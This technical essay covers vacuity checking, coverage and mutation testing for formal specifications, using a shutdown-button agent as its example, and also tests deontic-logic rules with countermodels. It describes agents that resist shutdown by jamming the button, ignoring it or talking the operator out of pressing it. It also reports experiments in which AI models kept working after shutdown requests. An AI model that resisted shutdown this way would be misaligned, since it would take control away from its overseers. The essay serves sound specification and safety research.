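# Countermodels and mutation testing for formal specifications of agent behaviour

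## How a formal specification of an agent can pass trivially

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. It starts from a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The designers also write a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A proof then establishes that the model meets the specification in every situation the model allows, whereas a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries this way. Researchers have also applied the method to agents, which are programs or idealised decision-makers that choose actions in response to what they observe.

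A proof that a model of an agent satisfies a specification does not show that the specification captures what anyone wanted. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ordinary software, where a specification can be so permissive that programs with different behaviour all satisfy it. Passing such a specification does not establish that a program does what its author intended. With agents, the worry is that a bad agent would also pass. A specification is discriminating if good agents satisfy it and the relevant bad ones do not. Two techniques look for specifications that are not discriminating. One constructs a bad agent that passes. The other, mutation testing, makes small changes to a system and checks whether verification then fails. The example of an agent with a shutdown button shows how both work.

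### The button and the formula

Time advances in steps. At each step, the agent is either working or off, and the operator either presses the button or does not. The operator can press at any step, even when the agent is already off, unless the agent has jammed the button. A run is an infinite sequence of these steps. Since the operator can choose differently at each step, every agent has many possible runs, and an agent meets a specification only if all of its runs do.

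The designers want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button. Temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with time, has two signs that help: G for "always" and F for "eventually". In the version most common in computer science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) describes, the future includes the present moment. The requirement becomes

G(pressed → F off)

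A specification can require that whenever the operator is pressing the button, the agent is off at that moment or later. Engineers use the same standard pattern to require that every print job eventually finishes.

Logicians use possible-world models to define signs such as G exactly. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that leads from some worlds to others, and a record of which basic statements are true at each world. "Necessarily A" is true at a world when A is true at every world the relation leads to from that world. If the worlds are moments and the relation leads from each moment to the later ones, "necessarily" means "always". Other readings of the relation give logics of duty or provability.

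### Four agents, of which three pass

Consider four agents that a designer might submit to this specification.

- The compliant agent works until the operator presses the button, then turns off and stays off.
- The blocking agent jams the button before the operator can reach it, and works forever.
- The idle agent is off from the first moment.
- The defiant agent works forever and ignores the button.

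The defiant agent fails because, on any run where the operator presses the button, "pressed" is true at some moment and "off" is never true afterwards. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a model, would return such a run as a counterexample. The other three agents pass, although only one of them is any good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* defines "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false or Q is true. The formula needs this definition because a compliant agent spends most of its time working with nobody at the button, and those moments must not count against it. The blocking agent passes because "pressed" is never true, which makes the conditional always true. Logicians call this kind of truth vacuous. The idle agent passes because "off" is true at every moment, so the conditional holds whether or not anyone presses the button. *Quantifying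 stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, a 2024 paper on shutdown, describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, and the formula does not measure usefulness.

Practitioners encounter the same problem even without an ill-behaved agent. In *Proving What's Possible* (2026), published in the newsletter Computer Things, the consultant Hillel Wayne considers the property that a worker in the "Retry" state eventually leaves it. If the system can never enter that state, a model checker confirms the property without warning that the confirmation is worthless. Kupferman observes in *Sanity checks in formal verification* (2006) that most model checkers explain a failure with a counterexample but give no further information when a check succeeds.

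Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they let any specification pass. Suppose someone verifying the defiant agent assumes that the operator presses the button at least once and also, with maintenance rules in mind, that the operator never presses it while the agent is working. The defiant agent never stops working, so none of its runs satisfies both assumptions. The specification only has to hold on runs that do, so the defiant agent passes. This is an instance of the principle of explosion, which says that a contradiction implies every statement. From P one may infer "P or Q" for any Q, and if not-P also holds, Q follows. The two assumptions therefore prove both that the defiant agent shuts down and that it does not.

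A direct test for contradictory assumptions is to try to prove something false. Silva and colleagues work with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their tool adds the claim "false" at the end of a proof and runs the verifier again. If the verifier proves the claim, the assumptions contradict each other and the tool rejects the result. If it can't, the assumptions may still be contradictory, because the verifier can miss a contradiction.

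### Adding what the formula left out

To rule out the blocking agent, the designers can require that the operator be able to press the button. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explains in *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) why it is worth proving that something is merely possible. An engineer may learn nothing about the real system from such a proof, but the engineer reasons about a mathematical model, and the model should allow every event that the system cannot prevent. A later note on the paper gives the example of a cash machine, where the model is wrong if nobody can push the button in it. When the system is an agent, the operator may be unable to press the button because the modeller forgot to allow it or because the agent prevented it, and the formula passes in both cases.

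The requirement can take a weak or a strong form. The weak form requires at least one run that contains a press. Wayne checks this by having the model checker test the claim that "pressed" is never true. If the claim fails, the counterexample is a run with a press in it. But an agent can satisfy both the original formula and the weak requirement by leaving the button free for ten moments, obeying any press during that time, and jamming the button afterwards. The strong form rules out this agent by requiring that a press be possible at every point: however a run has gone so far, it must have some continuation in which the operator presses the button. Linear-time logic evaluates one run at a time and, as Lamport notes, cannot express this requirement. Branching-time logic can express it because it treats the future as a tree of continuations.

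The idle agent calls for another condition, that the agent work until the operator presses the button. Temporal logic has a sign for "until", U, and here there is a trap. In its standard meaning "working U pressed" is true only if a press does eventually come, so a compliant agent whose operator never needs the button would fail. The condition has to allow for that case:

(working U pressed) or (G working)

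Each of the three conditions now removes exactly one bad agent.

| Agent | G(pressed → F off) | A press is always possible | Works until pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | holds | holds | holds |
| Blocking | holds | fails | holds |
| Idle | holds | holds | fails |
| Defiant | fails | holds | holds |

Philosophers have arrived at similar lists by argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses one that requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing.

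### Bad agents as countermodels

In logic, an argument is valid if every model that makes its premises true also makes its conclusion true. A countermodel is a model in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, and one is enough to refute the argument. Anyone who offers G(pressed → F off) as a specification of safe shutdown is arguing, usually implicitly, that any agent that satisfies the formula behaves as intended. The blocking agent and the idle agent are both countermodels to that argument. They refute the step from the formula to the intent, but not the proof that the compliant agent satisfies the formula.

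That step is hard to check mechanically because the designers' intent is rarely formal. If they could write all of it down, they would make it the specification. Somebody has to look at an agent that passes and judge whether it is what the designers wanted. Many unwanted agents still satisfy all three conditions. F puts no limit on delay, so an agent can pass even if it carries on for a thousand years after the press. An agent can also pass by turning off for one moment and then resuming.

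Other countermodels can only be described in a larger model. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI system the goal of being turned off, and warns that the system might first launch other powerful AI systems, for instance to make sure that its own shutdown succeeds. A model with one agent and one button cannot represent these other systems, or persuasion. If an agent talks its operator out of ever pressing the button, it keeps running without obstructing the button, so in the model it looks the same as a compliant agent whose operator is content.

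Experiments on real systems have the same problem. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of seven AI models working on software tasks, and counted how often the models carried on across 63,000 trials. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The experimenters also planted shutdown requests in files and query results. In runs where the models could not verify a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4% of genuine requests on one set of tasks, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the planted requests and failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine ones. A formula that counts a press by anybody as "pressed" would favour Gemini's behaviour.

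### Mutants of the compliant agent

Finding countermodels takes imagination, and mutation testing replaces some of it with a routine procedure. Programmers developed mutation testing in the 1970s to judge test suites. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a class paper in 1971, and he published the best-known account with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. As summarized in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019), they conjectured that tests that uncover simple errors are also good at uncovering much more complex ones.

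A mutant is a copy of a program, model or specification with one small deliberate change. A check, whether a test suite or a proof, kills the mutant by failing on it. If the check still passes, the mutant survives. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) use a formal specification instead of a test suite. One example is a verified program that returns the elements two arrays have in common. If one block of code is deleted, the program always returns an empty list but still verifies, so it passes trivially, like the idle agent.

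The compliant agent follows four rules: it leaves the button alone, turns off if the operator presses it, works otherwise, and stays off once it is off, whatever happens. Here are five mutants of this agent.

| Change to the rules | Resulting agent | G(pressed → F off) | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a press, work instead of turning off | Defiant | killed | killed |
| Turn off without waiting for a press | In effect idle | survives | killed |
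| Jam the button instead of leaving it alone | Blocking | survives | killed |
| Drop "once off, stay off" | Turns off, then resumes | survives | survives |
| Turn off if the operator presses *and the agent is working* | Compliant | survives | survives |

The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The original formula scores one in five, and the three conditions together score three in five. Replacing "F off" with "F G off", so that the agent must eventually be off for good, kills the fourth mutant. The compliant agent still passes, and the score rises to four in five.

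The score can't rise further, because the last mutant has a different rule but the same behaviour. An agent that is already off stays off anyway. No correct check could kill such a mutant, which is called an equivalent mutant. Many researchers leave equivalent mutants out of the count, which would make the final score four out of four, but someone first has to identify them. Silva and colleagues run the original program and each surviving mutant on the same inputs. A difference in output proves that the mutant is not equivalent, but matching outputs don't prove that it is.

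A perfect score also depends on which mutants were chosen. The five do not include the agent that changes its operator's mind through conversation, and no small change to these four rules would produce it, since the rules do not mention conversation. The 1978 conjecture helps little here because it concerns complex errors in a program, and this error is an omission from the model.

Mutation can also be applied to the specification, and Kupferman treats the two uses as essentially the same check. In *Mutation Operators for Specifications*, Black, Okun and Yesha mutate a formula of the same shape as the shutdown rule, in which every request must eventually make a system busy. Their changes include replacing one part of the formula with "true" or "false". Replacing "pressed" with "true" turns the shutdown rule into G F off, which requires the agent to be off at some point after any given moment,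 whether or not anyone presses the button. The idle agent satisfies this formula too, so its pass did not depend on the button. Replacing "F off" with "false" produces a rule that nobody may ever press the button, which the blocking agent satisfies. The compliant agent fails both altered formulas, as an agent should if it passed the original for the intended reason.

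## Checking why a temporal property passed

The systematic study of trivial passes began in hardware verification. Beatty and Bryant, who verified a microprocessor in 1994, used the term "antecedent failure" for cases where the "if" part of a formula never comes true. Engineers guarded against it by writing extra formulas by hand to confirm that the condition could occur. After several years of practice, the verification group at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa decided the problem was serious enough to need an automatic check.

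In 1997, Beer and three colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of whatever supplies the circuit's inputs). *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, by Armoni, Fix and colleagues, quotes this passage, as do several later papers.

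This summarizes one group's experience with one kind of product. The passage gives no count of designs or formulas, and it covers only first runs, when models and formulas are at their roughest. "Always" is also a weaker claim than it looks, because a run has no inputs other than the design, the specification and the environment. The passage is good evidence that experienced engineers regularly wrote properties that passed for the wrong reason, but poor evidence for any particular rate.

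### Replacing one part of the formula

Beer and colleagues defined vacuity in terms of the parts of a formula. A part does not affect the formula in a given model if the model would still satisfy the formula no matter what replaced that part. A model that satisfies a formula does so vacuously if at least one part does not affect the formula in that model.

Applying the definition directly would require infinitely many replacements. Kupferman and Vardi showed in 1999 that one replacement is enough for each occurrence of a part. Their four-step algorithm handles a much wider range of temporal formulas than the IBM method did.

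1. Check that the model satisfies the formula.
2. Pick one occurrence of a part and count the negations that apply to it. An even number gives the occurrence positive polarity, an odd number negative polarity.
3. Replace a positive occurrence with "false", or a negative one with "true".
4. Run the model checker on the altered formula. If the model satisfies this one too, the original pass was vacuous in that part. Otherwise, go on to the next occurrence.

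Polarity determines which constant makes the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing a positive part with false at every moment can turn the whole formula from true to false, but never from false to true. If a model still passes, it would pass with any other replacement there.

G(pressed → F off) is equivalent to G(not pressed or F off), so "pressed" is negative and "F off" is positive. The algorithm produces the same two mutants of the shutdown rule as before, G(F off) and G(not pressed). Replacing only "off" with "false" also yields G(not pressed), since "eventually false" is never true. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman derive the same pair for a circuit that must eventually acknowledge every request. The table gives the verdict on each of the three agents that passed the shutdown formula.

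| Agent | G(not pressed) | G(F off) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| Blocking | holds | fails | vacuous in "F off" |
| Idle | fails | holds | vacuous in "pressed" |

Some tools do only half of this check. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that learns models of physical control systems and verifies requirements on them. When a requirement passes, the tool checks whether the requirement's trigger can ever occur. This would flag the blocking agent but pass the idle one.

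Even the full check is easy to pass, because each altered formula has to fail on only one of the agent's runs. The agent that leaves its button free for ten moments and jams it afterwards passes. G(not pressed) fails on a run where the operator presses early, and G(F off) fails on a run where nobody presses and the agent works forever. The agent that turns off for a moment after a press and then resumes work also passes.

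The result can also depend on which runs are checked. Ball and Kupferman extend vacuity to testing, where a suite of tests may pass an altered formula that the whole system would fail. They call this weak vacuity, and it may mean only that the suite needs more tests. This matters for learned agents, whose behaviour researchers often sample. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) measures vacuity for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in episodes that end after a fixed number of steps. On a finite run, G(F off) holds exactly when the agent is off at the last step. If the operator pressed the button early in every recorded episode, a compliant agent's record would therefore pass vacuously. Recording some episodes without a press would fix this.

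### Witnesses, cost and yield

When an altered formula fails, the model checker returns a counterexample that serves as a witness, a run in which the original property holds for the intended reason. For the compliant agent, the counterexample to G(not pressed) is a run in which the operator presses the button and the agent turns off. The counterexample to G(F off) is a run in which nobody presses the button and the agent keeps working.

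The compliant agent needs both witnesses because none of its runs refutes both altered formulas. If a run contains a press, the agent is off for good afterwards, so G(F off) holds. If it contains no press, G(not pressed) holds. A run that refuted both would contain a press, a shutdown and then uninterrupted work forever, which only an agent that resumes after shutdown can produce. An engineer still has to read and judge the witnesses.

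In theory, the check takes at most about one extra model-checking run for each part of the formula, a bound that *LASA* (2025) restates in applying the method to security properties that language models write for chips. In practice, the extra time varies. Armoni and colleagues, several of them at Intel, timed seven properties of real processor designs. One took 1,936 seconds to verify and 2,051 to check for vacuity, while another took 611 and 16,132. A bounded model checker, which searches only for counterexamples up to a certain length, refuted all the altered versions of that second property in 25 seconds. Bounded checking works well when the original pass is not vacuous, because every altered formula then has a counterexample to find.

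Five of the seven Intel properties had at least one part that did not affect the result. The engineers found the check most useful when someone had simplified the model or added assumptions to make verification feasible, and had removed something important in the process. In one case, a wrong assumption about the environment had held a signal constant. The same thing could happen to a model of an agent if a modeller left out the operator to save states.

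In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi give the counts that the IBM report lacks. They checked 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 formulas that passed, 100 (about 21%) passed vacuously in at least one part. This is close to IBM's 20%, but probably by coincidence, because Purandare and Somenzi tried replacing every basic statement in each formula, while the IBM method replaced one selected part. The IBM method was applicable to 411 of their formulas and found vacuous passes in only 34. Purandare and Somenzi's more thorough check usually took about as long as plain model checking, because they evaluated the original and altered formulas together and reused intermediate results.

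The more thorough check found real faults. One model was a circuit that multiplies numbers, with a property that valid inputs should lead to a valid output. The IBM method reported no problems, but the property still passed after 20 of 24 replacements. Investigation showed that the model of the environment lacked an assignment to one input, and that an overflow could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. The output was also valid at all times, so the condition on the inputs was superfluous.

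But a thorough check also raises false alarms. For the dining philosophers problem, Purandare and Somenzi had written a property in terms of what each philosopher holds. The check flagged it because a shorter formula would have been enough, but the two formulas were equivalent, so the verification had lost nothing. This is the specification's version of an equivalent mutant. It shows that a flagged pass does not "always" indicate a real problem when the check is stricter than IBM's.

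Vacuity rates also vary widely with the material. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), on a verifier for industrial control programs, reports that 2 of 207 properties were vacuous, one of which concerned a second pump that the program never runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checking has become a standard step in commercial model checkers, but finds nothing equivalent for the hand-written checks in software that runs AI agents.

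### Changing the model instead

A vacuity check exposes the idle agent only if somebody submits that agent for checking. A designer who has written a compliant agent gets a clean result and no hint that the formula would also admit an idle one. Coverage, which Hoskote and colleagues introduced to model checking in 1999, can provide that hint. Borrowing from mutation testing, the verifier changes the value of one variable in one state of the model and checks the original formula again. If the formula fails, it covers that state. If it still holds, the variable's value in that state made no difference to the proof.

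The compliant agent is either working or off, and the operator is either pressing or not, which gives four states. Suppose every run starts with the agent working and nobody pressing, and the verifier flips the value of "off" in each state in turn.

| State | Change | G(pressed → F off) |
|---|---|---|
| Working, nobody pressing | off instead of working | holds, but now vacuously |
| Working, operator pressing | off instead of working | holds |
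| Off, nobody pressing | working instead of off | fails |
| Off, operator pressing | working instead of off | fails |

The third change fails on a run where the operator presses the button once and then lets go, and the fourth fails on a run where the operator holds it down forever. The first change passes because the formula never requires the agent to do any work, and the designer can see this even without having thought of the idle agent. If the designer adds the condition that the agent work until someone presses the button, the first change fails too. The second still passes, but this only means that the agent may turn off at the moment of the press, which is probably harmless. An uncovered state is a reason to recheck the specification, but sometimes the specification is fine.

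Changing values in this way does not produce the blocking agent. The verifier has to delete the step that leads from "nobody pressing" to "operator pressing". Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* that plain coverage is useless here. A linear-time formula has to hold on every run, and deleting a step only removes runs, so the smaller model is certain to pass. They propose checking whether it passes vacuously. Without the deleted step, the button stays unpressed, so G(not pressed) holds and the pass is vacuous. The formula therefore needs that step to hold non-vacuously. They call this vacuity coverage, to distinguish it from the older falsity coverage, where the formula fails.

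Kupferman argues that vacuity and coverage checks are essentially the same. Both start from a successful proof, change one component of the specification (for vacuity) or the system (for coverage), and repeat the verification. In both, a component is suspect if changing it does not affect the result. Vacuity coverage follows naturally from this argument and combines a mutation in the model with one in the formula.

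Because of this parallel, refinements developed for one check carry over to the other. Coverage researchers had distinguished between changing a state on every visit, on exactly one visit, or on some visits, and Kupferman applies the same distinction to the parts of a formula. The shutdown formula fails if "off" becomes "working" on every visit to the state "off, nobody pressing", but holds if the change happens on a single visit, because the agent is off again a moment later. The formula therefore allows a brief return to work after shutdown, which the vacuity check also did not detect.

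*A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) studies how mutants relate to one another, including how to order them. Polarity is a simple case of such an order, because once the hardest replacement passes, no easier one needs checking. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) extends the parallel beyond model checking to program verifiers, identifying the facts that a proof relied on instead of repeating the proof for every mutant.

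Vacuity checking tests one formula with one agent, so a clean result does not transfer to another agent. Coverage starts from a good agent and shows some of the bad agents that the formula would accept. This comes closer to testing whether a specification distinguishes good agents from bad ones, though only for bad agents that a small change to the good one can produce.

### Which replacements should count

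Armoni and colleagues proved that the main definitions of vacuity agree whenever every occurrence of a part has the same polarity. They disagree when a part occurs with both. An example is the rule that an agent which is off stays off:

G(off → X off)

X means "at the next step". The first "off" has negative polarity and the second has positive polarity. If a verifier replaces both with "true", or both with "false", the resulting formula holds in every model. Every agent that obeys the rule, including the compliant agent, would then appear to obey it vacuously. Intel's engineers could not avoid such cases, because their specification language had operators, such as "exclusive or", under which even a single occurrence has no definite polarity.

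The original definition is syntactic. It replaces both occurrences of "off" with the same formula, and a pass is vacuous if the rule still holds for every formula in the language. If the idle agent's model records only whether the agent is off, nothing in the model ever changes, so any formula about the present and future is either true at every moment or false at every moment. Every replacement then passes, and the idle agent's pass counts as vacuous. If the model also includes the button, one possible replacement is G(pressed → X pressed), which fails as soon as the operator lets go. The pass now counts as non-vacuous, although the agent behaves as before and the rule does not mention the button.

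Armoni and colleagues used an abstract example of this kind to argue that syntactic vacuity is unreliable. They also found a case where the verdict changed when the specification language gained an operator for referring to the past. In their semantic alternative, the verifier lets the truth value of the part vary freely, rather than substituting formulas for it, and checks whether the property still holds under every variation.

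A temporal property passes vacuously if it would still pass whatever value one of its subformulas took. There are two versions of this test. In structure vacuity, the subformula's value may vary from state to state of the model, but must be the same whenever a run returns to a state. Adding an irrelevant variable to the model can change the verdict of this version, and the computation becomes impractical as models grow. In trace vacuity, the value may vary at every step of a run. Armoni and colleagues prefer trace vacuity because it doesn't depend on irrelevant variables or on the specification language, and because an ordinary model checker can test for it by adding one variable that takes an arbitrary value at each step.

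Trace vacuity does not flag the idle agent's pass on the stay-off rule as vacuous in either model, because replacing both occurrences of "off" with a value that is true at one moment and false at the next would break the rule. That result would hardly satisfy a designer, since the idle agent obeys the rule only because it never does anything except stay off. Kupferman and Vardi's method detects this because it treats the two occurrences separately. Replacing the first "off" with "true" gives G(X off), which requires the agent to be off at every step after the first. The idle agent passes this stronger rule, but the compliant agent fails it on any run where nobody presses the button.

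Trace vacuity can also catch a vacuous pass that the occurrence method misses. G(off → off) is true of every agent, so it is worthless as a specification. The occurrence method replaces one "off" at a time, which gives G(off) or G(not off). The compliant agent fails both, so the method reports a non-vacuous pass. Trace vacuity correctly reports a vacuous pass, because the formula holds however the value of "off" varies. Armoni and colleagues concluded that a tool should run both checks and let the user decide which warnings to ignore. A formula like this one is faulty whatever the agent, and *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops criteria for finding such faults without a model. A specification fails these criteria if some mutation turns it into a simpler, equivalent formula.

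*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) shows that trace vacuity is also unreliable in branching-time logic. It proposes a definition that considers every model with equivalent behaviour and lets the value of the part being checked vary in each one. This definition agrees with trace vacuity on linear-time formulas, and with the syntactic definition when the part occurs only once. In general, it takes far more computation than model checking, but for properties that concern all continuations of a run, detecting a vacuous pass reduces to ordinary model checking.

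The shutdown example needs branching time to express the condition that a press is always possible. That condition mentions "pressed" only once, so the dispute does not affect it. Replacing "pressed" with "false" gives a formula that no agent satisfies, because it requires that "false" could always become true. An agent therefore cannot meet this condition vacuously, whereas it could meet G(pressed → F off) vacuously in two ways.

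## Rules of duty tested one by one with countermodels

Vacuity and coverage checks mostly deal with one formula at a time, but designers often give an agent several rules at once. The rules may then contradict one another, or one may follow from the rest and so add nothing.

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has had a standard test for both faults since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours. Later authors call the man Jones.

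1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that he tells them he is coming if he goes.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He stays at home.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect when someone breaks another duty. Real regulations contain many of these. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) gives an example from the Act. High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that has reason to think a system does not meet them must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

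Chisholm's four sentences could all be true together, and none seems to follow from the other three. A good formal version should therefore be consistent, meaning that some model makes all four true. It should also be independent, meaning that each sentence has a countermodel in which it is false and the other three are true. If a sentence has no such countermodel, the other three already imply it, so deleting it would produce an equivalent mutant of the specification.

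### Four translations into standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic uses possible-world models that relate each world to the worlds that are ideal by that world's standards. The necessity operator is written O and read as "it ought to be that". O A holds in a world when A is true in every world ideal by that world's standards. Each world must have at least one ideal world, which rules out conflicting duties, because O A and O(not A) would together require an ideal world where A is both true and false.

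Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". Sentence 1 becomes O g and sentence 4 becomes not g. Sentences 2 and 3 each have two possible translations, because O can apply to the whole conditional or only to its second half.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | not g → O(not t) | inconsistent |
| g → O t | not g → O(not t) | consistent, but 2 follows from 4 |
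| O(g → t) | O(not g → not t) | consistent, but 3 follows from 1 |
| g → O t | O(not g → not t) | consistent, but 2 follows from 4 and 3 from 1 |

The first row is closest to the English. By sentences 1 and 2, Jones goes in every ideal world, and tells in every ideal world where he goes, so O t holds. Sentences 3 and 4 give O(not t), which is a contradiction, so by the principle of explosion every act becomes a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that dropping the requirement that ideal worlds exist removes the contradiction, but then everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

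In the second row, g → O t is true simply because Jones does not go. The rule would still hold if t were replaced with "he burns their house down". This row also implies that Jones ought to go and not tell anyone, which nobody would conclude from the English sentences. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity.

The third row has a similar fault. Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell" and "if he does not go, he tells" are both vacuously true in all of them. A designer who checked only for consistency would accept any of the last three rows.

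### Ranking the worlds

One common remedy is to treat conditional duty as a single notion, written O(t / g) and read "given g, it ought to be that t". In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed ranking worlds from best to worst and counting O(t / g) as true if t holds in all the best worlds where g holds. A plain duty O g means that g holds in the best worlds overall.

Two basic statements give four kinds of world. Suppose the best is the one where Jones goes and tells, the next best is the one where he does neither, and the other two tie for last. In the actual world, he does neither. All four sentences are then true:

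- O g holds because Jones goes in the best world.
- O(t / g) holds because, of the two worlds where he goes, the better is the one where he tells.
- O(not t / not g) holds because, of the two worlds where he stays at home, the better is the one where he does not tell.
- "Not g" holds in the actual world.

This model proves consistency. Independence takes four countermodels, each of which changes either the ranking or the actual world.

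| Sentence made false | Ranking, best first | Actual world |
|---|---|---|
| 1. O g | neither; goes and tells; the rest | neither |
| 2. O(t / g) | goes without telling; neither; the rest | neither |
| 3. O(not t / not g) | goes and tells; tells without going; the rest | neither |
| 4. not g | goes and tells; neither; the rest | goes and tells |

In the third row, for example, the best world where Jones stays at home is now one where he tells, so sentence 3 fails. Sentences 1 and 2 hold because going and telling is still best overall. Each countermodel is a mutant of the original model, and exactly one of the four sentences kills it. The original ranking also avoids the pragmatic oddity, since it does not rank going without telling as best.

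### Letting a program look for the models

Nitpick, a model finder built into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL (a program that checks proofs step by step), can run both tests automatically. The user first defines the deontic logic inside Isabelle, treating each statement as a function that gives true or false at every world. To test consistency, the user runs Nitpick to search for a model of all four sentences. To test independence, the user enters four conjectures, each stating that three of the sentences imply the fourth, and Nitpick searches for a countermodel to each. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use Chisholm's puzzle this way with students, and a companion program draws Nitpick's countermodels as graphs.

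*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses the same tools for a more ambitious purpose, which is to design the rules that govern autonomous systems. In the intended architecture, an AI planner proposes an action and a separate reasoner checks it against formal legal or ethical rules before the system acts. The paper's framework, LogiKEy, lets designers change the rules, the underlying logic and the test cases independently.

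Their data-protection example has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them, under an agreement with the customer.
4. It has processed the data of a European named Peter unlawfully.

The first two rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the third comes from outside it. In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of these sentences, and one of Isabelle's provers derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought not to erase them, and that someone called Mary ought to be killed.

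Benzmüller and colleagues then switched to system E, a logic of ranked worlds devised by Lennart Åqvist, which takes about 30 lines to define in Isabelle. This time Nitpick found a model, the provers timed out without deriving a contradiction, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

The question about Mary is useful because the consistency test can pass trivially. System E puts no conditions on the ranking of worlds, and a "best" world must be at least as good as every alternative. If the ranking leaves all worlds incomparable, there are no best worlds, so O(q / p) is vacuously true for every p and q. Any set of conditional duties therefore has a model, but in that model killing Mary is also a duty. A countermodel to that duty shows that the rules also have a model in which best worlds exist.

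Changing the definition also prevents this. A version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* makes the conditional duty O(q / p) true only if p and q both hold in some world and q holds in every p-world ranked at least as high as that one.

### When the search finds nothing

Finding a countermodel settles a question, but failing to find one usually doesn't. In *Nitpick*, Blanchette and Nipkow describe their program as fundamentally a finite model finder, which approximates infinite sets by finite ones. In the data-protection example, Nitpick's failure to find a model only suggested that the rules were inconsistent in standard deontic logic, and the derivation of a contradiction proved it.

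Some theories have no finite models. Lawniczak and Benzmüller formalised a logic of time, duty and agency in which one can state that a particular agent brings something about. Isabelle's provers derived most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model, probably because all the logic's models are infinite. That would make the logic unsuitable for this kind of testing. The researchers also tried adding agents to a simpler logic of duty. For one version, Nitpick found no model with more than one possible world, and with only one world, an agent has no alternative to what it actually does.

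Sometimes Nitpick finds no countermodel and the provers find no proof. This left several questions open in studies of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, settled them by proving the statements, so no larger search could have produced a countermodel.

### Which duty applies now

The main objection to the ranking account is that it gets Jones's duty wrong. He is not going, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. It seems to follow that he ought not to tell them. But on the ranking account he still has an unconditional duty to tell them, because he does so in the best world overall.

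The data-protection example has the same problem. In the best worlds, the company has processed Peter's data lawfully and kept them. System E therefore implies an unconditional duty to keep the data and only a conditional duty to erase them, although the company has in fact processed them unlawfully. A company using such a tool would want to know whether it should erase the data. The published tests of system E don't check this, although the tests of standard deontic logic do.

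Philosophers call the missing inference, from p and O(q / p) to O q, factual detachment. Defenders of the ranking account argue that Jones cannot escape the duties that come with helping just by failing to help. Critics question the use of a conditional duty if nobody can ever draw a conclusion from it. A common compromise allows the inference once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. In the four-world model, this means deleting the worlds that can no longer be reached. Once it is too late for Jones to go, the best remaining world is the one where he neither goes nor tells, so he ought not to tell. Past unlawful processing is also settled, so the company ought to erase the data.

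The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this helps, but calls it puzzling that "if p, then it ought to be that q" should be an idiom whose meaning doesn't come from "if" and "ought". The rival approach keeps the two words separate, gives "if" a stronger meaning than in ordinary logic, and allows factual detachment without restriction. It has trouble with a different case. Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother, and that if he kills her, he ought to do it gently. Unrestricted detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain. The compromise avoids this conclusion because the killing is not yet settled.

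José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead use separate operators for ideal and actual duties. *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) lists the seven requirements they set for a solution. Besides consistency and independence, these include being able to derive both kinds of duty, being able to state that someone has violated a duty, and avoiding the pragmatic oddity. In their system, the Jones in Chisholm's example ideally ought to go and tell, but once he has firmly decided to stay at home, he actually ought not to tell.

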